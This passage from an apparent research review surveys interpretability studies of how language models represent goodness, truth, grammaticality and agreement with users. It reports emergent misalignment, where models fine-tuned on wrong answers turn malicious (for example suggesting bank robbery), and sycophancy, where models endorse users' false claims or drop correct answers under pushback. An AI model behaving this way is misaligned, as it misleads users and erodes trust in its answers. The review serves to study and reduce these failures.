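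The reader also asked whether the vectors track the total reward of a route, and Han replied that he didn't know but expected them to separate high-reward routes from low-reward ones. In davidafrica's version, the rewarded symbol adds 20 points, the punished one subtracts 10, and each step subtracts 0.1. A route of 5 steps to the rewarded symbol earns about 19.5 points, while one of 40 steps earns about 16. The shorter route should score higher on the axis if the axis measures how well things are going, but the two should score the same if it only separates good outcomes from bad ones.

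## Whether "good" and "true" share one axis

The functional welfare axis links reward in a maze to both pleasant emotions and correct answers, so models may represent "good" and "true" in related ways. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) makes the strongest claim of this kind, that models judge what is good and what is true along a single direction, the valence-assent axis. Valence is how positive or negative something is, and assent is the model's acceptance of a claim.

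### An axis from opinions

Lu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers. They gave it 175 value statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked it to reply A to support the statement or B to oppose it. In a second version, the model rated its support from 0 to 9.

To find the axis, they used 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer, and computed the first principal component, the direction along which these activations vary most. This step uses no labels. At layer 28, the component accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and projections onto it correlated at 0.89 with the model's decisions. No other component correlated above 0.3. They chose this layer because the axes from the two answer formats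 were most similar there (0.76).

They then derived two more axes in the same way. For one, the model judged whether words such as "gain" and "loss" are positive or negative. For the other, it judged whether statements about the alphabet, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", are right or wrong. When they projected the activations from the word task onto both the word axis and the opinion axis, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.964. The correlation was 0.995 for the alphabet task and 0.988 for simple sums.

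The opinion axis also influenced how the model rated news headlines. Adding it to the activations made the ratings more positive, and subtracting it made them more negative.

In one test, the model had to reason before saying whether one word comes before another alphabetically. When the researchers steered it towards a wrong answer, it often produced false reasoning to match. For example, it argued that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h". Asked whether toads are frogs, it listed differences between them when steered towards "no", and explained that toads belong to the same group as frogs when steered towards "yes". Lu and colleagues call this the subordination of reasoning.

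Steering does not always change the reasoning, though. In one of the paper's examples, the 14-billion-parameter model under strong steering correctly wrote that "house" comes before "ice", but then answered that the opposite claim was right. The 7-billion-parameter version made the mistake about "i" and "h" without steering, and slight steering towards "wrong" corrected it.

The main results held in eight chat models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In all eight, pushing along the axis shifted both opinions and headline ratings. Pushing against the right answer to factual questions also made all eight produce more false reasoning that fit the false answer.

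### The case that the axis means "yes"

These tasks have more in common than goodness and truth. Each asks for a verdict, and the researchers read the activation just before the model gives it, where earlier experiments on truth had found the coming verdict encoded. The approving answer is also always at the same end:

| Task | Approving answer | Disapproving answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | A (support), or 9 | B (oppose), or 0 |
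| Headlines | M (positive), or 9 | N (negative), or 0 |
| Single words | Positive | Negative |
| Alphabet and sums | Right | Wrong |
| Factual questions | Yes | No |

The axis could therefore represent readiness to give an approving answer, whatever the question. The controls rule out some simpler versions of this explanation. The axis can't just make the letter A more likely, because the main task uses the letters M and N. The approving option comes first in every two-way choice, but the rating scales show that the axis doesn't just favour the first option.

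In another control, the model chose between two words without being asked a question. Steering changed its choices on 80 pairs such as "honest" and "deceptive", but not on 20 neutral pairs such as "banana" and "apple". This result is the hardest to explain as readiness to say yes, since there is no claim to accept. But the 80 pairs include "correct" and "incorrect", "true" and "false", and "support" and "oppose". Steering may just make approving words more probable, which would connect the axis to valence without showing that the model uses valence to judge facts.

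None of the controls reverses the question by asking the model whether a statement is *wrong*. With that question, pushing the valence-assent axis upwards should produce more "no" answers if the axis represents truth, and more "yes" answers if it represents readiness to approve. Jiang and colleagues' value axis passed a similar check, but the valence-assent axis has not been tested this way.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis follows the facts or the model's answers. On the alphabet task, the smallest model was right 69% of the time. Its projections onto the axis predicted its own answers with an AUROC of 0.999, but the correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.719. The researchers conclude that the axis mainly reflects a model's own confidence, and "assent" is a fair name for that. The largest model was an exception, because its projections predicted the correct answers (0.999) better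 than its own answers (0.938), although it was right only 78% of the time. In that model, the axis seems to reflect more than the answer the model is about to give.

Valence can be studied without a verdict by having models read text without answering a question. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) gave models about 50 short passages for each of nine categories, such as joy, fear and a neutral baseline, averaged the activations within each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. In Llama-3-8B, this direction separated positive from negative film-review sentences with an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.828 for a probe trained on thousands of labels. Ablating it lowered sentiment classification accuracy by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points in three models, while ablating random directions lowered it by less than one point.

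Models therefore have a direction for valence that doesn't depend on answering a question. But adding Radwan's axis steered Llama and Mistral models and not Qwen or Gemma models, while adding the axis from opinions steered all four families. The tasks and model versions differ, but one plausible explanation is that the opinion axis also encodes the answer the model is about to give. Projecting true and false statements onto Radwan's axis would test the link between "good" and "true" more directly.

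### Why a correlation of 0.995 proves less than it seems

The scores on the axes match almost perfectly, but the axes are only moderately similar. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the opinion axis has a similarity of 0.56 to the word axis and 0.64 to the alphabet axis, on a scale close to cosine similarity.

Truth probes showed the same pattern. The correlation between the two axes' scores equals their covariance-weighted cosine, so it is barely affected by differences between the axes in directions where the activations hardly vary. Principal component analysis also makes a high correlation likely, because it picks the direction of greatest variation in each task. The correlation of 0.995 therefore shows that the opinion axis can sort alphabet statements, but it doesn't show that the two axes are the same.

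A similarity of 0.56 or 0.64 is still far above chance in a space of 5,120 dimensions, so the tasks share something, but it might be only the last step. A model could judge opinions, words and the alphabet with separate components that each write their result onto a common direction, which selects approving words. Scores would then correlate across tasks, and steering along that direction would change every kind of answer, even though the judgements themselves had nothing in common. Lu and colleagues expect the axis to have little influence where no verdict is needed, as in computing 3 + 8.

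Researchers could separate these possibilities by ablating the shared axis and fitting new probes for truth and for valence on the remaining activations. If both probes worked, the model would have separate signals for truth and valence in addition to the shared axis.

### Good deeds, good sentences and expensive watches

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models mix up moral, grammatical and economic value by varying each independently. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very good, such as donating a kidney, to very bad, such as selling fake cancer medicine. For each sentence, they made four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors and four more that mention an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or an expensive watch.

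People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05, with about 41 raters per sentence), while Qwen2.5-7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, although the sentence has no errors. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water.

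The table shows how strongly each model's ratings of grammar and economic value correlated with the right standard and with human moral ratings.

| Model | Grammar: human grammar ratings | Grammar: human moral ratings | Economic: retail price | Economic: human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
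| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

Cho and colleagues call this mixing "value entanglement". For grammar, it appeared mostly in open models, and model size did not predict it. For economic value, it also appeared in small closed models but not in large closed ones.

The economic results are harder to interpret. The models had to rate the economic value of a whole sentence, and a donated kidney arguably has high economic value regardless of which watch the nurse is wearing. The researchers compared these ratings with retail prices, not with human answers to the same question, so people might also have mixed morality with money. The grammar results have a proper human baseline and are more convincing.

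Rarity could have explained the grammar results, since both immoral acts and ungrammatical sentences might be unusual in the training text. Cho and colleagues measured the probability Qwen2.5-7B assigned to each sentence. Improbable sentences got lower grammar ratings, but probability had little relation to the moral ratings. When the researchers used sentences that were equally probable at every level of grammaticality, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was still 0.40.

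The same mixing appeared in the activations. The researchers built a difference-of-means direction for each kind of value and projected the test sentences onto it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the moral and grammatical scores correlated at up to 0.75. Base models showed the effect too, so chat training did not create it. Cho and colleagues suspect it comes from the many meanings of "good" and similar words in ordinary text.

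These results support overlap between kinds of value, but not a single axis. Morality distorted grammar ratings, while grammar barely affected moral ratings. If both ratings came from one axis, each should distort the other. Economic value fits a single axis even less well. In Qwen2.5-7B, moral and economic scores had a correlation of 0.37 in an early layer but −0.80 in a middle one, where morally better deeds tended to have lower economic scores.

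To test whether moral information causes the errors, the researchers reversed each activation's component along the moral direction:

$$h' = h - 2(h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

The intervention was ablation at double strength, chosen because ordinary ablation gave unreliable results. In some middle layers, it brought Qwen2.5-7B's grammar ratings closer to human ratings. It also raised the correlation between economic ratings and prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Moral ratings became less accurate, as expected.

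So the moral direction interferes with the other judgements, and the model has better information about grammar and price than its ratings show. It is unclear why reversing the direction repairs the ratings. If morality affected grammar ratings only through this direction, reversing it should make the model rate immoral sentences as more grammatical than moral ones. Perhaps the reversal happened to cancel moral influence that reached the ratings by other routes.

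### Grammar has its own direction

If models represent quality along one general direction, a direction that identifies grammatical sentences should also identify true or plausible ones. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested this in 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The models read the sentences without answering questions about them, so a tendency to answer "yes" can't affect the results.

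Li and Kim fitted difference-of-means directions to one type of grammatical error and tested them on others. A test counted as a success if the direction beat one fitted to shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. About 56% of the tests on other grammar datasets succeeded, but only 11% did when they applied the grammar directions to datasets on truth, plausibility, how easy a sentence is to picture and similar properties. Directions fitted to those properties rarely worked on grammar either.

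The smallest models may hardly represent truth at all, and the researchers read only the last layer, so some of these failures may reflect a weak truth signal there. A second test avoids this problem. The researchers removed each grammar direction's overlap with the average direction for the other properties, and the grammar direction worked as well as before. When they instead removed its overlap with the average direction for other grammar datasets, it stopped working.

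Grammaticality is also distinct from the probability of the text. Li and Kim fitted directions to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a direction for probability would give the wrong answers. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. However, even in five of the strongest models, the directions classified only about two thirds of English sentences correctly.

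Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion using logistic regression probes trained on ordinary sentences and copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probes were better than text probability at detecting real grammatical errors and worse at detecting implausible events. The probes also worked across languages. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on English had an AUROC of 0.83 on Swedish, compared with 0.66 for text probability.

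At least one kind of quality therefore has its own signal when a model only reads text. Since the model has this separate signal, the mixing that Cho and colleagues found in grammar ratings must come from moral content interfering with it.

### Wrong answers that make a model bad

Training experiments provide evidence for a link between "wrong" and "bad". In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

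Insecure code is harmful as well as wrong, so Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tried other kinds of error in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and science, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers did not. For instance, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

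Reinforcement learning had the same effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, it became more misaligned as training went on. A reward is only a number and contains much less information than a written example, so they suggest that training draws on a representation the model already has.

Many wrong answers about health or cars could hurt someone. To separate falsehood from harm, *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) trained models on false answers with no harmful content, in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more strongly a model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became. In mathematics, misaligned responses rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong.

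The models gave the wrong answers they had learned, but on multiple-choice questions they still assigned higher probability to the true ones, so they had not simply come to represent the false answers as true. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the misalignment comes from the conflict between what a model outputs and what it represents as true.

### A shared feature or a bad character

Training a model on wrong answers could make it behave badly because "wrong" and "bad" share an internal feature, which training on either would strengthen. Cho and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind, in which different forms of harm are close together in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The rival explanation is that the model takes on a character. Someone who keeps giving wrong answers is probably careless, dishonest or malicious, and a model trained to write like that person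 will behave like them in other situations.

The features that Wang and colleagues found fit the second account better. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they call the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others respond to sarcasm and satire. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the reasoning of some of the retrained reasoning models.

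The toxic persona feature also separates badness from error. Adding it made the model recommend more illegal actions but did not make it less accurate, whereas a single feature for "wrong and bad" should have done both. Other features, including one for sarcasm and satire, did increase factual errors.

Context also matters, as it would if the model were adopting a character. The security-course version of Betley and colleagues' experiment uses the same faulty code but implies a responsible author. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) placed identical harmful answers in a model's prompt, either as examples of the model's own behaviour or as evidence about someone else. Harmful answers spread to other topics much more when the examples were presented as the model's own behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found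 that training on human-written stories about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers based on the same stories did.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the character account more directly in Qwen2.5-14B. The model read the same response after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Since the response was identical, differences in its activations had to reflect who was supposedly speaking. Nadaf built a small set of directions from these differences before any fine-tuning on bad data.

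Removing these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. These results don't settle the question, because the directions could partly represent bad advice. The two speakers differ in how good their advice is as well as in character, and removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was training on.

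Nadaf also found other evidence against a simple feature for badness. He calculated how far the first training step would push the model towards misaligned answers. Relative to the size of the step, ordinary friendly chat pushed it slightly further than insecure code did. The same code with an educational purpose pushed it slightly less than the insecure code, as the character account predicts. But after full training, the models trained on educational code were at least as misaligned as those trained on insecure code, so he did not reproduce the original contrast in behaviour.

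The character account also has problems. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of bad data. Some of the models that became harmful described themselves as misaligned, but others identified as aligned AI systems. This may be because the training also damages a model's ability to keep characters consistent and distinct (*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

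Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject both accounts. They found no misalignment direction that transferred between misaligned models, and report that the effects differ from those of a change in persona. Instead, the trained model behaved worse the closer a test question was to the training data in the original model's activations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a compatible pattern in OLMo 3 7B. After training on wrong career advice, the model behaved worst on questions about safety and harm, but it also gave some misaligned answers on more distant topics.

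Similarity could explain where misalignment spreads, but not why training on wrong sums leads to malice rather than to more wrong sums. The better explanation at present is that models associate errors with the kind of person who tends to be both wrong and bad. This association doesn't require a single direction that measures both truth and goodness.

Steering towards truth can make a model less safe. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) built a direction from wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. Steering away from it improved factual accuracy but also made the model comply with more harmful requests. If truth and goodness were one axis, the same steering should have made the model refuse more harmful requests.

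## Agreement with the user, and how it differs from truth

People may rate an answer highly because it agrees with them, even if it is false or unsafe. If training rewards agreement, a feature for "a good answer" could partly represent "an answer this user will like". Sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy, is therefore a hard test for any proposed general direction for correct or good answers.

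### Agreement, right and wrong

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separate three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | The model repeats a user's false claim | The user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model answers 5 |
| Genuine agreement | The model repeats a user's true claim | The user believes that 18 − 12 is 6, and the model answers 6 |
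| Sycophantic praise | The model flatters the user, whoever is right | The model tells the user "You are brilliant" before answering |

They used arithmetic and eight sets of simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answers correctly when the user doesn't suggest an answer, so ignorance can't explain a wrong answer. For each behaviour, they took the difference of means between replies that show it and all other replies.

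In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are almost identical in layers 2–10, with a cosine of about 0.99. Their cosine then falls to about 0.07 by layer 25. In the middle layers, the directions separate the two behaviours with an AUROC above 0.97. Praise has a separate direction throughout, with a cosine below 0.2 to either kind of agreement.

These results don't require a special feature for sycophancy, because two simpler features would produce them. Let $a$ be +1 if the reply agrees with the user and −1 if it doesn't, and let $\tau$ be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose the relevant part of the activation is

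$$a\, v_A + \tau\, v_C$$

where $v_A$ represents agreement and $v_C$ correctness. If all four combinations are equally common, comparing sycophantic agreement with everything else gives a direction along $v_A - v_C$, and the same comparison for genuine agreement gives $v_A + v_C$. When $v_A$ and $v_C$ are perpendicular, the cosine between these two directions is

$$\frac{\|v_A\|^2 - \|v_C\|^2}{\|v_A\|^2 + \|v_C\|^2}$$

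This equals 0.99 if the agreement vector is 14 times as long as the correctness vector, and 0.07 if they are nearly the same length. On this reading, the early layers mostly represent whether the reply matches the user's claim, and the middle layers represent correctness about as strongly as agreement.

To test whether the directions affect behaviour separately, Vennemeyer and colleagues steered with each one and measured its selectivity:

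$$s = \frac{\text{change in the target behaviour}}{\max(1,\ \text{largest change in another behaviour})}$$

Both changes are in percentage points. If steering raises sycophantic agreement by 12 points and changes praise by 3, the selectivity is 4. The denominator is set to at least 1 so that a tiny side effect doesn't produce a huge ratio. The table shows the two changes, averaged over layers.

| Model | Direction | Change in target | Largest other change |
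|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The two-feature account also predicts this selectivity. When the user is wrong, adding $v_A - v_C$ pushes the model towards the user's answer for two reasons: that answer is both agreeable and incorrect. When the user is right, the two parts oppose each other, so genuine agreement hardly changes. The unsteered models almost never agreed with wrong answers on these easy questions, so the experiment shows that steering can create sycophancy but couldn't test whether steering can remove it.

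SycophancyEval is a harder test, in which the user's questions include misinformation, such as the suggestion that a secret military base lies beneath Denver Airport. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the misinformation in 49.8% of its replies. Selectivity was 4.5 for sycophantic agreement, 2.9 for genuine agreement and 14.3 for praise, so the two kinds of agreement could still be separated, though less cleanly.

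The evidence from longer conversations is weaker. SYCON-Bench records the turn, from 0 to 5, at which a model first stops challenging a user's false assumption. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made this happen only 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. The number of times the model changed sides rose by 0.14 for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement, which is almost no difference.

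### Giving way to "Are you sure?"

A user can also object without proposing another answer. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small models questions from TruthfulQA, then replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma-3-4B changed 40.7% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and Llama-3.2-3B changed 51.7%.

Linear probes could detect this behaviour almost everywhere. In Gemma's residual stream, they reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. But only a few attention heads in the middle layers gave useful control:

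| Where the researchers steered | Gemma-3-4B, correct answers abandoned | Llama-3.2-3B, correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Random directions also helped in Llama, so part of its improvement doesn't depend on the probe. The remaining effect is large on TruthfulQA but smaller elsewhere. On MMLU exam questions, steering the heads lowered Llama's rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, while a random direction lowered it to 61.9%.

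Genadi and colleagues then compared their direction with a truthfulness direction from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li et al., 2024). The two should be nearly opposite if giving way to the user were simply a move away from truth, but their average cosine across heads was only −0.22, and they shared about a third of their 32 most informative heads. The steering result is more convincing, because ordinary cosines can miss shared structure. Steering Gemma towards truth made both its first and second answers more accurate, but the model still abandoned correct answers about as often. Steering against sycophancy made it stand firm more often, with little effect on its first answers.

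Accuracy and the tendency to keep a correct answer thus seem to be partly separate in this model. This is evidence against a single quality feature that controls both, although the result may also arise because a truthfulness direction derived from single questions works poorly within a dialogue.

### Facts and opinions

Sycophancy about facts may differ from sycophancy about matters of opinion, which have no correct answer. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared the two using conversations in which the user pushes back after the model has either corrected a false claim or taken a neutral position on the user's opinion.

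| Model | Cosine between steering directions | AUROC, facts to opinions | AUROC, opinions to facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.11 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Gemma seems to use nearly the same direction for both kinds of giving way to the user, while Llama's directions are mostly separate. In both models, a probe trained on a mixture of the two kinds scored at least 0.92 on each, so the success of a jointly trained probe is again little evidence that a feature is shared. Steering Llama with two separate directions reduced sycophancy about opinions to 7%, compared with 14% for one combined direction.

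Pandey likewise found that the direction for agreeing with opinions was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual error (absolute cosines below 0.14), even though many of the same attention heads contribute to both. A direction that detects deference on contested questions may therefore be of little use for detecting when a model accepts a false claim.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, propose three modes of sycophancy. A classifier that saw only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, while a linear classifier using the activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards. But a linear classifier with thousands of input features can perfectly separate the study's 948 situations under almost any labels, so the result is meaningful only if it holds on situations the classifier hasn't seen. The modes also respond most strongly to different inputs,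 so the activations may partly reflect those inputs.

### A direction that suppresses correct agreement

Most tests of steering against sycophancy check only whether the model agrees less with users who are wrong, so a direction that made it disagree with everyone would pass. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) therefore tested Llama-3-8B on both sides of each topic. For example, the user claims that the Earth is flat in one conversation and that it is round in another.

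The model was sycophantic on some topics, agreeing both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. It agreed with 93% of statements on topics like these, and with 96% of correct statements on settled scientific questions. Buchan then steered the model with the average difference between its activations when disagreeing and when agreeing. This reduced sycophantic agreement by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with correct facts, by 14% on one measure and 20% on another, so the model became less likely to agree that the Earth is round.

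The activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied different subspaces, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. Buchan therefore describes the distinction as readable from the activations but not writable through them, at least with this method. Buchan also finds it puzzling that the steering direction affects sycophantic agreement so much more than the other kind.

The gap could be explained by the model agreeing more strongly with known facts than with matters of taste before steering. Suppose its log-odds of agreeing are 3 for a matter of taste and 6 for a known fact. The agreement rates are then 95.3% and 99.8%, which are almost impossible to tell apart in the 20 trials Buchan ran per item. If steering subtracts 5 from both log-odds, the rates fall to 12% and 73%, close to the actual rates of 9% and 72%. Factual agreement may survive steering simply because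 a statement's truth also makes the model more likely to agree.

The results also depend on the prompt, which cast the model as a friend having a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, agreement on the sycophantic topics was only 5%, and steering reduced correct agreement more, from 100% to 70%. In Mistral-7B, the same method barely reduced sycophancy, so the detailed findings come from a single model.

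### Two models with no usable direction

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts, before a model replies to an objection, whether it will give in. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answered trivia questions and then faced four kinds of objection, including bare doubt, a claim of expertise and an emotional appeal. The models changed correct answers to wrong ones 42% and 43% of the time, respectively, but corrected wrong answers only 13–14% of the time.

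Qwen gave way more often to bare doubt than to emotional appeals (50% compared with 38%), while Llama gave way more often to emotional appeals (52% compared with 38%). This difference makes it less likely that all models share a feature for giving way to pressure.

The researchers compared pairs of objections to the same question, one that the model resisted and one that it didn't, which removes the effect of question difficulty. In a pilot with 52 examples from Qwen, a difference-of-means direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples used to build it, but only 0.53 on held-out questions. With all the data, the best held-out scores were 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, far below the minimum of 0.70 that the researchers had set in advance for a usable direction. The same procedure perfectly detected whether an objection was present at all, so it can find a strong signal.

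This null result covers only one position in the residual stream of two very small models, so the models may still have an internal representation of giving way to the user. The result does show that a direction can look convincing when researchers test it on the examples they used to find it.

### Why the results differ

The four studies gave the name of sycophancy, or something close to it, to different comparisons:

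| Study | What the user does | Replies compared | What the researchers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | States an answer | Agreement with a false claim, and all others | Residual stream, end of the sentence |
| Genadi and colleagues | Doubts a correct answer | Giving way and standing firm | Mainly individual attention heads |
| Buchan | States an opinion or a fact | Agreement and disagreement | Residual stream, before the reply |
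| Aamir and Bin Adil | Doubts a correct answer | Giving way and standing firm | Residual stream, before the reply |

Buchan compares agreement with disagreement and ignores correctness, so in the two-feature account the resulting direction lies along $v_A$. It should weaken both sycophantic and genuine agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues' direction for sycophantic agreement lies along $v_A - v_C$ and should leave genuine agreement largely intact. The two results therefore don't conflict, and a fair comparison would apply the dual-stance test to both directions in the same model.

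Timing may explain much of the null result. A probe applied before the reply has to predict a mistake, whereas activations taken after a wrong answer appears can already reflect it. Genadi and colleagues found that their most informative heads attend to the user's objection and to the model's apologetic opening, so their probes may partly detect that the model has already started to back down.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) replaced the outputs of single attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with their outputs from a run without the user's opinion, to find which heads carry that opinion. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same whether the user named an option, described the answer in other words or proposed it in a second turn. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten were the same. Experiments where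 the user states an answer therefore test partly different mechanisms from experiments where the user only expresses doubt.

Quite different directions can reduce sycophancy, so success at reducing it doesn't identify a unique sycophancy direction. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues steered two models with ready-made directions for playing a Skeptic, a Judge or a Devil's Advocate. On philosophical opinions, these reduced sycophancy on average 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy direction in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B, although their cosine similarities with that direction were below 0.17 in absolute value. In a small check, the Skeptic and Judge directions left Qwen's answers correct on all 16 factual claims, so they didn't make it contradict everything.

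In Qwen, random directions also reduced sycophancy, and the role directions beat the random average by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations. Roles such as Peacekeeper didn't reliably increase sycophancy. The Gemma result is therefore the better evidence that steering along several distinct directions can make a model less sycophantic.

### When sycophancy arises in training

Researchers commonly blame sycophancy on preference training, the stage that rewards answers people like. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some sycophantic behaviour increases after this stage, but that the evidence is mostly observational and rarely separates the effects of the learned reward and the optimisation method.

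*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual explanation on three models whose developers released versions from each stage of training. Instruction tuning, which comes before preference training, teaches a model to imitate example answers. The table gives sycophancy rates in per cent. The social test measures how often a model shows behaviours such as validating a user's feelings or avoiding direct advice.

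| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
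| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy rate in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points in OLMo's agreement with users' opinions, came from a final training stage that rewards answers a program can check. Base models often abandon correct answers, but this may be more because their answers are unstable than because they defer to the user. The opinion and social tests still support the main conclusion that most of the sycophancy is present before preference training begins.

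Yang and colleagues also built a sycophancy direction for each model and projected that model's training data onto it. Examples from instruction tuning and preference training scored about equally in two of the three models, but there were 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in every model came from instruction tuning. Many of the top examples contain warm words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the direction may partly track a friendly tone.

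These results don't rule out a role for preference data. In all three models, the answers that raters chose scored higher on the direction than the ones they rejected, so preference training does favour whatever the direction tracks. Much of the instruction data also came from stronger models that had already gone through preference training, and it could have passed on their tendencies. Agreement could therefore become mixed with quality in a general quality feature at several stages of training, even if nobody explicitly rewards agreement.

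### Whether the right answer survives

A model that agrees with a user's false claim may still represent the right answer internally, or the claim may change what the model represents. Pandey argues for the first possibility, concluding that models detect the user's error but still agree. Across twelve open models, between 40% and 87% of the attention heads most sensitive to a user's mistake were also among those most sensitive to false statements in general. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false claims from 28% to 81% but hardly changed its accuracy at judging statements. The shared heads were still present after an update to Llama's post-training cut sycophancy from 39% to 3.5%.

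The experiments support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Pandey found the error signal by comparing all prompts with a wrong opinion to all prompts with a right one, whether or not the model agreed. Gemma-2-2B resisted most of the wrong opinions, so the signal may come mainly from those cases. Silencing the heads made the model agree more, which suggests that the signal normally helps it resist. The signal could be weak or absent when the model agrees with a wrong opinion.

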